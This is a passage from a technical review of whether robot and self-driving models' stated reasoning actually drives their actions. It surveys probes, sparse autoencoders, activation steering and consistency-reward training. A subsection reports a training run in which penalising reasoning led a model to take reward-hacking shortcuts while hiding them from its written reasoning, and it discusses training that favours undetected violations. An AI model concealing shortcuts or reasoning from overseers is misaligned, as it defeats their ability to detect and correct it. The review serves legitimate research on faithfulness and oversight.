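| Robot | Instruction "soup", no text | Instruction "soup", text "butter" | Instruction "pick something up", text "butter" |
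|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its text | Soup | Soup | Either |
| Text first | Soup | Butter | Butter |
| Instruction first | Soup | Soup | Butter |

A tester cannot tell these robots apart by deleting the text. Making the text conflict with the instruction identifies the robot that gives its text priority over the instruction. To tell the other two apart, the tester also has to make the instruction uninformative. Jia and Mu similarly distinguish whether a language model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what it writes next.

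Tests that give robots conflicting texts sometimes produce a clear result. Trinh and colleagues describe a test of another robot model, GraspVLA, in which experimenters paired its reasoning with instructions for a different task. The robot completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task in the instructions. On that test, GraspVLA behaved as it would if its stated reasoning determined its actions.

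DeepThinkVLA's result is less clear because many of the swapped names refer to absent objects. With corrupted reasoning, the robot may have followed the instruction in most runs only because it couldn't follow the reasoning. With restored reasoning, it may have followed the reasoning only because it couldn't follow the instruction. A better test would use only objects that are in the scene and record which of the two named goals the robot reaches. It would also include runs with an instruction such as "do the next task", so that only the reasoning identifies the goal.

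The scene needs to be changed too. When Fang and colleagues gave robots new instructions in familiar scenes, the gripper touched the named object in 39.0% of runs on average. This rose to 64.4% when they removed the object the robots had learned to fetch there. Some of the increase may come from having fewer objects to choose from, but the familiar object had probably been hiding part of the instruction's influence. Removing the familiar object could also reveal a rationale's influence on the action.

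Another way to weaken the scene's influence is to make the usual movements fail. Yin and colleagues restricted the robot's joints so that it had to do familiar tasks with different movements. Replacing the reasoning with placeholders then lowered success from 72.6% to 68.8%, a larger loss than under normal conditions. They credit reinforcement learning with making the reasoning relevant to the action. But before reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered success from 64.8% to 60.5%, a slightly larger loss, so this comparison does not support their explanation.

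A positive result found only under special conditions applies only to those conditions. If the arm follows the text only when the instruction is vague, it is using the text as a backup for the instruction. The text can then explain what the robot did after "pick something up", but not why it fetched the soup when someone had clearly asked for soup.

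## What an explanation of the controller requires

Changing the text an agent writes or receives can reveal whether the text steers the arm, but the controller determines many details of a movement without writing anything. Explaining those details requires testing the controller's behaviour or examining its activations.

A complete explanation would supply four things. The table gives an invented example of each.

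| The explanation must supply | Example for the subgoal "pick up the soup" |
|---|---|
| What information the controller uses | The word "soup", and the can's position and label in the camera images |
| How its action would change if that information changed | If the can moves, the hand follows. If the label faces away, the hand goes to the nearest can |
| The range of situations in which the subgoal's name describes the action correctly | Counters where the cans stand upright and do not touch |
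| How likely the controller is to succeed | 94% within that range, but 70% if the can is wet |

Someone who knows what information the controller uses, and how that information affects its movements, can explain why the hand came from the left. The explanation should also state the range of situations it covers, because a name for the controller's behavior can be right in one kitchen and wrong in another. One controller, for example, went to the soup's old place after the objects had changed sides. The explanation also needs a success rate, or it would leave out the execution gap.

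### Imitating the controller with a decision tree

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate the controller. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fits a decision tree to an agent's states and actions. To explain an action, the method follows the tree's yes-or-no questions for the state in which the agent took it and collects the answers. A language model receives these answers, a description of the task and some examples, and writes an explanation in ordinary English.

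One test case is a simulated search-and-rescue grid in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The engineer may explore every room before clearing anything, or clear rubble as soon as it finds some. In some positions both strategies lead to the same step, such as going east. Their paths through the tree can still be distinguished, because the questions on the exploring engineer's path are mostly about unexplored rooms and those on the other path are about rubble. An expert checked 20 explanations of such steps taken by exploring agents. Explanations based on the tree gave the right strategy in 90% of cases, while explanations based on raw recordings never did. But for agents that cleared rubble first and had a short-term goal, the language model predicted the next action correctly in 40% of cases with the tree and 75% with the recordings.

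Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree doesn't model causes. The fitting procedure picks whichever questions best predict the agent's actions. If the soup was always on the left and the butter always on the right, "is the command 'soup'?" and "is the named object on the left?" predict its actions equally well. So the tree identifies information the controller might use, but researchers have to change that information to test whether the controller uses it. The agents in these tests followed hand-written rules, which let the researchers check explanations against the true reasons but probably made the agents easier to imitate than a neural network.

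An earlier paper on the method, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), adds that the trees work only with "non-dense inputs", which would seem to exclude raw camera images. For a robot arm, engineers would first have to turn the images into a list of named facts. If the list left out the milk carton, the explanation could not mention it, however much the carton affected the arm.

### Fidelity, accuracy and unfamiliar situations

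A surrogate's fidelity is how often it chooses the same action as the controller, while its accuracy is how often it chooses the right action for the task. A surrogate can't maximize both if the controller makes mistakes. Suppose the task is to pick the soup, but the controller picks the tomato sauce in dim light, which affects 10% of runs. A surrogate that always picks the soup has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity, while one that copies the mistake has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. An engineer who compared them by task success would choose the first, which doesn't show the controller's mistake.

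More generally, if a surrogate is right in 97% of cases and the controller is right in 90%, the two must disagree in at least 7% of cases, with the surrogate right and the controller wrong. People are most likely to want an explanation in those cases. The tidier surrogate is useful for describing what the controller is supposed to do, but it can't explain why the gripper closed on the sauce.

A copy may also have high fidelity only in familiar situations, partly because small errors accumulate when it acts on its own. If it errs in 1% of steps, its chance of completing 200 steps without an error is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Each error may lead to a state that the original agent never reached, for which the copy has no training examples. Zhang and colleagues use DAgger to reduce this problem. The tree acts, the original agent supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree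 reaches, and the researchers add these examples and fit the tree again.

A tree used as an explanation only has to describe the controller, which still moves the arm. The tree needs to be right about the states the controller reaches when circumstances change, such as in a new kitchen. DAgger adds the states the tree's own errors lead to, and these may all be in the old kitchen. A tester would therefore have to measure fidelity separately for new layouts, lighting and objects. It would also help to move the can and check that the tree and the controller respond in the same way, since agreement on separate scenes can hide differences in their responses to a change.

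### Success probabilities and divided rewards

Another kind of explanation from behaviour reports what an action is likely to achieve. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, trained an agent to steer a spaceship on a grid of 100 squares. It had to get away from some black holes, fetch a shield and then enter a wormhole, and they trained it on each subtask separately. For every square $s$ and move $a$, they calculated

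$$P(s,a) = \frac{T_{\text{success}}(s,a)}{T_{\text{total}}(s,a)},$$

which is the number of times the agent made that move in a successful attempt, divided by the number of times it made the move at all. A template turns the result into a sentence. When someone asks why the ship went down and not left, the answer is that going left gave a 25% chance of escaping the black holes and going down gave 60%.

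This estimates how likely the controller is to succeed at each subtask. But the counts come from training, when the agent was still trying out moves, so the trained agent may do better than 60%. The agent also picks moves by their estimated future reward, which a neural network computes separately, and doesn't use these probabilities to choose. So the difference between 60% and 25% may be true and helpful without being the reason for the move.

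Muñoz and colleagues also average the tables for the three subtasks to get a figure for the whole mission. This average is not the probability of completing the mission. If the chances of completing the subtasks are 90%, 80% and 50%, each given success in the one before, the average is 73%, but the chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%. Another difficulty is that a robot with cameras never sees exactly the same state twice, so engineers would have to group similar states or train a model to estimate the probability.

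If an agent learns from rewards, engineers can also divide the reward into parts, such as progress towards the object and a penalty for collisions. The agent learns a separate estimate $Q_c$ of future reward for each part $c$ and chooses the action with the highest total. The explanation for choosing $a_1$ over $a_2$ is the list of differences

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

Suppose moving left is estimated at 8 for progress and −1 for collisions, and moving right at 7 and −5. Moving left is better by 1 on progress and by 4 on collisions, so the arm moved left mainly to avoid a collision. This explanation is faithful to the choice because the agent does compare the totals.

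The estimates are ambiguous on their own because they depend on what the agent will do later. Suppose the robot has to fetch both soup and butter, and a milk carton stands near the soup. A low collision penalty for moving left might mean that the arm will go around the milk to the soup, or that it will soon turn back for the butter. A reader who knows that the current subgoal is "pick up the soup" can tell which is meant. Muñoz and colleagues mention an existing method that combines divided rewards with subgoals in this way. The method still doesn't explain which part of the image led to an estimate of −5. It also can't explain the many vision-language-action models that learn only from recordings, because they have no reward estimates to divide.

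### What probes can read

The following studies look inside single vision-language-action models that receive an instruction and output movements without writing any reasoning. Such a model can serve as the controller in a layered agent, with the subgoal as its instruction.

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which predicts some quantity from a layer's activations $x$ by a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\xi} = w^\top x + b$$

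Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on examples where they know the true value. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) did this for four models in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. On new examples, the probes accounted for 81% to 100% of the variation in the hand's position and 53% to 99% of the variation in its orientation. Probes for the model's next movement did considerably worse. One of the models, OpenVLA, receives a single image and no measurements of the robot's joints, so any information in its activations about the hand's position must come from the image.

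*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives an example of information that a probe can read but the model may not act on. In all five models tested, a probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when one of the models, π0.5, was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

They conclude that vision mostly outweighs language when the scene makes the goal clear. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, still succeeded in 96% of runs on the LIBERO suite where the scene nearly identifies the task, but in only 12% on the suite where it doesn't. The conclusion holds less well for π0.5, whose success on the first suite fell from 91.0% to 31.6%, and it doesn't hold for SmolVLA, which never succeeded there in 500 attempts. Some of these failures may have occurred because an empty instruction is unusual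 input, and not because the models lacked information.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns its own list of patterns, called features, and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, $b$ is a fixed baseline, $d_i$ is a feature and $z_i$ is its strength. The list may contain thousands of features, but only about 64 can have nonzero strengths at once in the studies below. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something people can name, such as the gripper closing.

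Researchers usually judge the reconstruction by how much of the variance in the activations it explains, but Grant and colleagues found that a reconstruction can score well on this measure and still make the robot fail. π0.5 plans 50 steps of movement at once and has separate activations for each step. When they averaged the activations over the 50 steps before encoding them, the reconstruction still explained more than 95% of the variance. But when they ran the robot with the reconstruction in place of the original activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, grasping it and finishing the task. The robot needs these differences, but an autoencoder trained to reproduce averages can score well without them.

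The size of this failure depends on the procedure. Encoding each step separately gave a success rate of 81.3%. Another model, X-VLA, did better with averaging (80%) than without it (51%). In small tests on three models other than π0.5, adding the autoencoder's output to the original activations, which preserves what the autoencoder missed, removed most of the harm from averaging.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure without averaging, so averaging can't be the whole problem. In a middle layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but success fell from 68% to zero when the robot ran on it. OpenVLA picks each of seven action values from 256 levels, so a tiny error can change the level, and the errors add up. In failed runs, the robot typically stopped moving. In π0.5,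 which outputs continuous values, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested. Running the robot on the reconstruction is therefore a much better check than explained variance.

A good reconstruction still doesn't show what the features mean. Jin and colleagues looked for features whose activity changed at moments such as a grasp or a release, and switched them off one at a time. In OpenVLA, this lowered average success from 68.0% to 48.8%, while switching off randomly chosen features had no effect. In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, switching off almost any highly ranked feature reduced success to nearly zero. They interpret this as general sensitivity, not as evidence that the features represent particular events. A feature that every task needs may not explain any particular task, and Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

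### Replaying another task's activations

Activation injection applies an interchange intervention throughout an attempt at a task. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations while it completed one task. They then gave it a different scene and instruction, and at every time step they replaced the activations in the last two layers of the part that produces movements with the recorded ones. The arm should adapt to the new scene if the recorded activations represent something like "go to the named object", but repeat its old path if they represent that particular path.

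To score the result, they checked whether the robot's actions pointed more toward the replayed task or the task it had just been given. The table gives the share of episodes closer to the replayed task, with and without near-ties. With near-ties included, the figures for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 use the direction of the hand's movement instead of the action itself.

| Model | Near-ties excluded | Near-ties included |
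|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The figures of about half for SmolVLA and GR00T average very different results. In SmolVLA, overwriting the part that produces movements led to the replayed task in 78.6% of episodes, compared with 25.6% for the part that processes images and language. For GR00T, the rate ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% across task suites.

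For π0.5, the content of the activations mattered, since random activations of the same size gave 45.5%, close to chance. But the score can be high even if the robot doesn't retrace the whole path. Shuffling the recorded time steps still gave scores between 70% and 87%. Comparing complete hand paths gave 90.7% on one suite and 45.8% on the suite with the longest tasks, although that suite had only 24 episodes.

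They repeated the test on a real arm trained on seven tasks. When they injected activations from a block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 runs, even though the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it first reached for the toy but couldn't grasp it. Without injection, it never carried out the other task.

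Next they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the gripper went to the recorded position, closed and then released there. It grasped empty air, or the wrong block if one was in that place.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the controller's movements are tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The injection experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the last two layers are so close to the output. Injection combined with the random noise from the recorded run made the simulated model output exactly the recorded action. Every controller has to turn "the soup" into a hand position at some point, and injection this late is much like playing back a recorded movement, which would go to the old position however the controller normally finds objects. Without injection, the same real arm did reach for the displaced object. The 50 runs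 therefore show that the last layers don't correct a movement by checking the scene again, but they don't show that the whole controller ignores where objects are.

Runs without injection better show the range in which a subgoal's name is correct. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark that moves the objects in familiar tasks, which lowered π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found one task in which π0.5 failed from 25 consecutive starting arrangements but succeeded from 23 of the 25 on one side and 20 of the 25 on the other. "Pick up the soup" might therefore be a good description of π0.5's behaviour in one arrangement and a poor one in the next. To complete the explanation, a tester would also need to record where the hand went when π0.5 failed.

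A different experiment by Grant and colleagues is more informative about how the instruction reaches the action. They replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and added a single pattern to an early layer of the part that processes images and language. The pattern was the average difference between that layer's activations with the real instruction and with the filler. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs. It did so in 12 runs with the filler alone, 6 with a random pattern and 139 with the real instruction. Similar edits worked in three of the other four models. This is good evidence that the pattern carries the goal, at least when no other instruction competes with it.

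### Steering speed, height and choice of object

Several groups have changed activations to adjust how a robot moves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) labelled individual neurons by the words each neuron's output makes most likely. They then forced groups of neurons with labels such as "slow" or "high" to a fixed value. In simulation, the "fast" groups moved the hand 27.7% further on average than the "slow" ones. On a real arm, "low" produced the lowest paths and "slow" the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified model's movements, so the result concerns what the steered model planned. The researchers also found that a neuron's meaning can change from one model or task to another.

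Jin and colleagues adjusted height by amplifying single features. Amplifying one by half raised a bowl's highest point by 6.1 centimetres on average, and amplifying another raised it by 7.2 centimetres in a different task. The robot completed the task in all 50 runs. One of the two features came from a random sample, not from the ranking by events, so researchers can control a movement through a feature they had no prior reason to think represents height.

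Buurmeijer and colleagues steer with probes, and distinguish whether a quantity can be read from the activations from whether it can be controlled through them. To keep a quantity below a limit $\xi_{\max}$, they make the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's prediction down to the limit:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If the limit on lifting is 10 centimetres and the probe predicts 16, adding $u$ lowers the prediction by exactly 6. The mathematics guarantees the new prediction but not the robot's behaviour, which has to be measured. The table shows how often π0.5 made the preferred choice with this method, with the neuron method of Häon and colleagues, and with a reworded instruction, as a share of runs. The wine bottle was simulated and the other objects were real.

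| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Neuron method | Probe method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Object choice is closer to the meaning of a subgoal than speed or height, so the last two rows are the most relevant to a layered agent. They show that the probe's direction in the activations can determine which object the robot takes. To explain why the unmodified robot took the fork in 48% of runs, researchers would also have to connect the direction to something in the scene or the instruction, for example by moving the fork and checking whether the probe's prediction and the robot's choice change together.

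Steering may also be unnecessary for control. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that restricting the commanded movements, which requires no knowledge of the network, worked well for the height limits, although the lower limit needed some tuning.

### Mechanism or tested contract

There are two views of how much of this people need to know before they can rely on a controller. On one view, safety requires understanding the mechanism. Häon and colleagues point out that classical robots come with explicit models of their movement and control, which engineers can inspect when something goes wrong. They also contrast certifying a robot for a single factory task with placing it in new environments and expecting it to behave well. Tests can't cover every environment, so on this view people need to know how the controller works to predict what it will do in a new one.

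The other view is that a tested contract is enough. A contract specifies what the controller does, under what conditions and how reliably. For example, when told to "pick up the soup", the robot lifts it in at least 95% of attempts if the soup is upright, within reach and not touching another object. Users of many other components rely on specifications like this without knowing how those components work.

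A contract needs to cover more than task success. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven robot models on measures such as how steadily the target object approached its goal and how far other objects moved. π0.5 and VLA-JEPA had nearly the same success rate on LIBERO, 96.6% and 97.1%, but π0.5 displaced other objects about seven times as far on average. For someone with glasses on the counter, that matters more than the half-point difference in success. Smoothness scores can also mislead, because a robot that barely moves will score well even though it fails the task.

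The reliability part of a contract takes many runs to establish. If $n$ independent runs all succeed, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The robot picked the banana in all 50 runs, which rules out only failure rates above about 6%, and only for that setup. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

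The number of conditions makes this harder. Suppose ten features of a kitchen, such as dim light or a wet can, may each be present or absent. Testing all 1,024 combinations 3,000 times each would take over three million runs. If testers knew that the controller's behaviour did not depend on six of the features, they would need only 16 combinations and 48,000 runs. Even partial knowledge of the mechanism can make a contract practical to test, but only if that knowledge is correct. Someone who took the injection results to mean that the real arm always goes to old positions would have predicted the wrong behaviour for the unmodified controller, and could have discovered the mistake with a single run in which the object was moved.

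We still seem far from fully understanding the mechanism. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features, 28% to 92% of the cases they tried showed no effect, depending on the model. This suggests that networks spread a concept over several features. Häon and colleagues say that reliably connecting a network's internal structure to its behaviour is still an unsolved problem. Jin and colleagues also point out that a controller's features are harder to name than a language model's, because controllers output movements, not words.

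A requirement to explain the whole mechanism would therefore rule out every current learned controller, including those that work reliably in a narrow setting. A tested contract is a more reasonable minimum for such settings, since it supplies the range and the success rate. If testers also move objects and change commands one at a time, the contract can cover much of what people need to know about which information the controller uses and how it responds to changes. A contract is much less convincing for a robot that will work in unfamiliar homes, or where a single rare failure could kill someone. In those cases, it should at least include limits that don't depend on the network, such as a cap on speed or force.

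Partial knowledge of the mechanism is still useful when a contract fails. Grant and colleagues suggest that if a robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the part that produces movements, and if it never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the part that processes images and language. They derived this rule from failures they caused by injecting faults, so engineers would need to check it on faults that arise naturally.

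Both kinds of account also go out of date. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a controller worse at following instructions, so a contract for the earlier version may no longer hold. A neuron that represented "up" before fine-tuning may no longer do so, and researchers would have to retest both.

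## Making the layers agree, and what it costs

Engineers can also try to train an agent so that its stated reasons match its actions. Foutter and colleagues did this with single models that write a rationale and then drive. They trained a second model to detect inconsistencies and used its scores as a reward. Consistent rationales became much more common, but it is less clear that the rationales came to determine the driving.

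### Better driving without better reasoning

Engineers usually train such driving models in two stages. The model first learns to reproduce recorded drives with annotated reasoning. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each scene several times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after the second stage on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator looked at the camera image and the reasoning from both versions, and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's planned path was closer to the recorded one.

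If the second stage improved the driving by improving the reasoning, the path should have improved mainly where the text did. This was partly true for the car's sideways position, where the later version most reliably did better than the earlier one when its text was also better. But it often did better when both texts were equally poor, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier text. For distance along the road, when the two versions wrote similar texts, the later version improved about as much whether or not those texts fit the scene.

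So better driving is not evidence of better reasoning. The comparison also doesn't show that the model ignores its text, because nobody changed the text to see whether the path would change. The later version might have made better use of an unchanged sentence such as "slow for the curve". Some of the six categories also contain few of the 200 scenes.

### A critic for five links

The critic, Pinocchio, is a small vision-language model that estimates the probability that two items are consistent. It checks the five pairs used in Proposition 1, which run from the scene to the planned path. Its 40,000 training examples came in equal parts from four sources: rationales that Google's Gemini wrote for recorded drives, the driving model's own output, examples with one item swapped in from another drive, and examples that Gemini subtly falsified. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled each pair as consistent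 or inconsistent.

Four people labelled 100 of the examples to check Gemini's labels. Leaving out ties, Gemini matched their majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The critic reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent pairs and on inconsistent pairs) of 78% to 94%. It did worst on the scene description and on the link between that description and the justification.

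The labels for that second link also depart from the definition. In the formula, the link runs from the scene description to the justification, but Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and disregard the description. A justification could therefore pass without following from anything the model had written before it.

During reinforcement learning, each attempt earned the reward

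$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{(u,v)} \log c(u,v) + r_{\text{format}}.$$

ADE is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, $c(u,v)$ is the critic's probability that a pair is consistent, and the last term rewards output in the right format. The logarithm heavily penalizes a single bad link. If all five links have a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them falls to 0.01, the sum is about −5.0, and the drop lowers the reward as much as 4.5 metres of extra path error would.

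### Results against rival rewards

Foutter and colleagues trained the model on about 100,000 drives in the United States and tested it on about 20,000 in Germany. The comparison models started from the same point and differed only in their reward.

| Reward | Path error | All five links consistent | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
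| Path error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Match with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Own text makes the path more likely | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Other text makes the path less likely | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Critic | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Training with the critic raised full consistency 18 percentage points above path-only training, but it also raised path error by about 4%. Its lead over the next-best method was 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 points on separate American drives. The next-best method, whose reward came from a model that compared each rationale with the one Gemini had written for the same drive, produced better scene descriptions. The critic was weak at judging descriptions, which probably made the model it trained worse at writing them.

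Path-only training ignores the text, yet it raised full consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%. The descriptions hardly improved, and most of the gain came from the links to the path. A path that follows the road better is also more likely to fit a sensible sentence, so agreement can rise even when training does not reward it.

The reward in the fifth row comes closest to testing influence. The model earns it if its original path becomes less likely when its text is replaced with text written for a different manoeuvre. Full consistency barely differed from path-only training, but the text may still have gained influence that this score can't detect. A ranking of the six models by influence might therefore be quite different.

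The reward in the fourth row poses another danger because it favors any text that makes the model's own path more predictable, even if the words lose their ordinary meaning. Full consistency ended up slightly lower than before reinforcement learning. The critic offers some protection against the model using words as a private code, since it stays fixed during reinforcement learning and was trained on labels based on ordinary meanings.

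### One judge for training and testing

Gemini wrote the rationales that the driving model first learned from, labelled the critic's training data, and judged the results in the table. Training against the critic therefore pushes the driving model towards whatever Gemini accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. The human check used examples from before this training, so it can't show whether such mistakes became more common.

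A few mistakes by Gemini could produce the critic-trained model's lead over its closest rival. If 55% of the rationales from each model are truly consistent and Gemini passes all of these, but also wrongly passes 5% of the rival's inconsistent rationales and 14% of the critic-trained model's, the measured rates are 57% and 61%. The gain over path-only training is much harder to explain this way. If the true rate were 40% for both models, Gemini would have to wrongly pass about 6% of the path-only model's inconsistent rationales and 36% of the critic-trained model's. So the critic probably did improve consistency a good deal, but whether it beat the closest rival is uncertain. People could settle this by labelling the final models' output.

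### Invented hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. To test this, they used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming car or a fallen cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes, and then to compare each model's output for the original and altered images. In a scene with a cyclist, the path-only model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing, and the critic-trained model planned to brake.

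The critic-trained model got full marks for a rationale and path that fitted both the hazard and each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. If Gemini scored each scene once, this reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference between about five scenes and three. Two equally good models would split eight successes at least that unevenly 73% of the time. Alpamayo 1.5 also differs from the critic-trained model in much more than its reward, so the path-only model is a fairer comparison. It also succeeded in about three scenes.

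The separate scores for text and path are more informative. The critic-trained model's path responded properly to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%), but its text did so in only 12 (18.2%). In at least nine scenes, the path got full marks and the text did not. Some of those texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely, but the gap suggests that the image can still affect this model's path when the text doesn't clearly state the hazard. All of these scores concern planned paths that no car drove, even in simulation.

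### How rewarding the text can improve the text alone

An agent can earn a reward for consistency by acting on its text, or by writing text that better describes what it would have done anyway. Take the soup robot whose movements follow its text in 30% of runs and agree with it in 93%. If training raises the accuracy of its reports from 90% to 99%, agreement rises to

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.99 = 0.993.$$

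The reports are more accurate and the reward is higher, but overwriting the text still changes the movement in only 30% of runs.

*Alpamayo-R1* notes that training on annotated drives does not guarantee that a model's actions reflect its reasoning, so NVIDIA's engineers added reinforcement learning with three rewards to Alpamayo's training. The first was a grade from a large reasoning model for whether the text was logical and had the right causes for the scene. The second was for agreement between text and action, and the third was for the quality of the path. The reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 when the engineers included the reasoning reward. But when they rewarded the reasoning alone, path error rose and agreement between text and action fell, compared with the model before reinforcement learning.

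*Alpamayo-R1* reports that its finished model went off the road 35% less often in simulation than a version that only planned paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. This suggests that training with reasoning helped the model drive, but driving results can't show that the reasoning text was faithful.

Even with the full set of rewards, Alpamayo could still produce a path without relying on its reasoning text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the part of the model that produces the path receives activations for the images, the car's recent motion and the prompt, as well as the reasoning. Training can make the text more useful to this part, and may have done so in Alpamayo 1.5, but it doesn't remove the other inputs. Whether the path depends on the text remains a relevant question for newer models, since NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning on Alpamayo 2 Super, which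 NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes as having three times as many parameters as its predecessors.

#### When training penalises the text

A penalty can also change the text more than the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over this small run, which was not part of any production model, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted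 in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46 and the mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for taking a shortcut and an average of 0.6 for an honest attempt, but loses 0.5 if it mentions the shortcut. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but taking it without mentioning it still earns the full point. Once the model happens to try this, training favours it.

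The size of the effect in Google's language model doesn't carry over to a layered robot, but pressure on the text may still change only the text if that is the easier way to a higher reward. If engineers rewarded a robot's planner for convincing reasons, it could learn to write more convincing reasons for the same subgoals. Foutter and colleagues' critic rewards agreement and does not penalise admissions, but it mainly checks what the text states. A rationale could still pass if it omitted the real cause, or if it was vague enough to fit many paths, such as "adjust speed to the conditions".

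Leaving the text out of the reward isn't a complete remedy either. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from an analysis of incentives that training can favour motivated reasoning, which serves a desired conclusion, even when the reward doesn't score the reasoning. Suppose a car's path depends on its text, and the car is rewarded for arriving early. If it writes "the light is still yellow" and drives through a red light, training may reinforce that sentence. The rationale would be faithful, because it determined the action, but false about the scene.

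### The trade-off between faithfulness and robustness

An action that depends on the rationale inherits the rationale's errors. An action that ignores the rationale is safe from those errors, but the rationale then doesn't explain it. Let $m$ be the share of runs in which the agent follows its text, $q_T$ the share of texts that lead to the right action, and $q_S$ the share of runs in which acting directly on the scene would be right. If the agent is equally likely to follow good and bad texts, its success rate is

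$$m\,q_T + (1-m)\,q_S.$$

For the soup robot, with $q_T$ at 90% and $q_S$ at 100%, always following the text lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. But if acting directly on the scene were right only 70% of the time, always following the text would raise the success rate by 20 points. Following the text seems most likely to help in unusual situations that take some reasoning. For example, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to stop for a yellow left-turn arrow only after Karnik and colleagues had corrected its text. On routine drives, the images usually suffice, and following the text adds risk for little benefit.

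Among the driving models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, ORION's text described nonexistent objects 60% to 72% of the time in scenes with pedestrians, compared with 3% to 21% for the two Alpamayo models. ORION could still drive because its path did not depend on what the text meant. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote fewer false descriptions but acted on them, and it got stuck on an empty road because its text described speed bumps that weren't there.

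### Limiting what the rationale can do

A false "speed bump ahead" causes a delay, while a false "road clear" can cause a collision. Engineers could therefore let the text slow the car down but never let the car exceed the speed that a separate obstacle detector allows. A false "road clear" would then be harmless whenever the detector worked. This rule would not prevent needless stops, so Alpamayo 1.5 would still have been stuck. If the text falsely reports an obstacle in 3% of scenes and the detector does so in 1%, the car stops needlessly in up to 4%.

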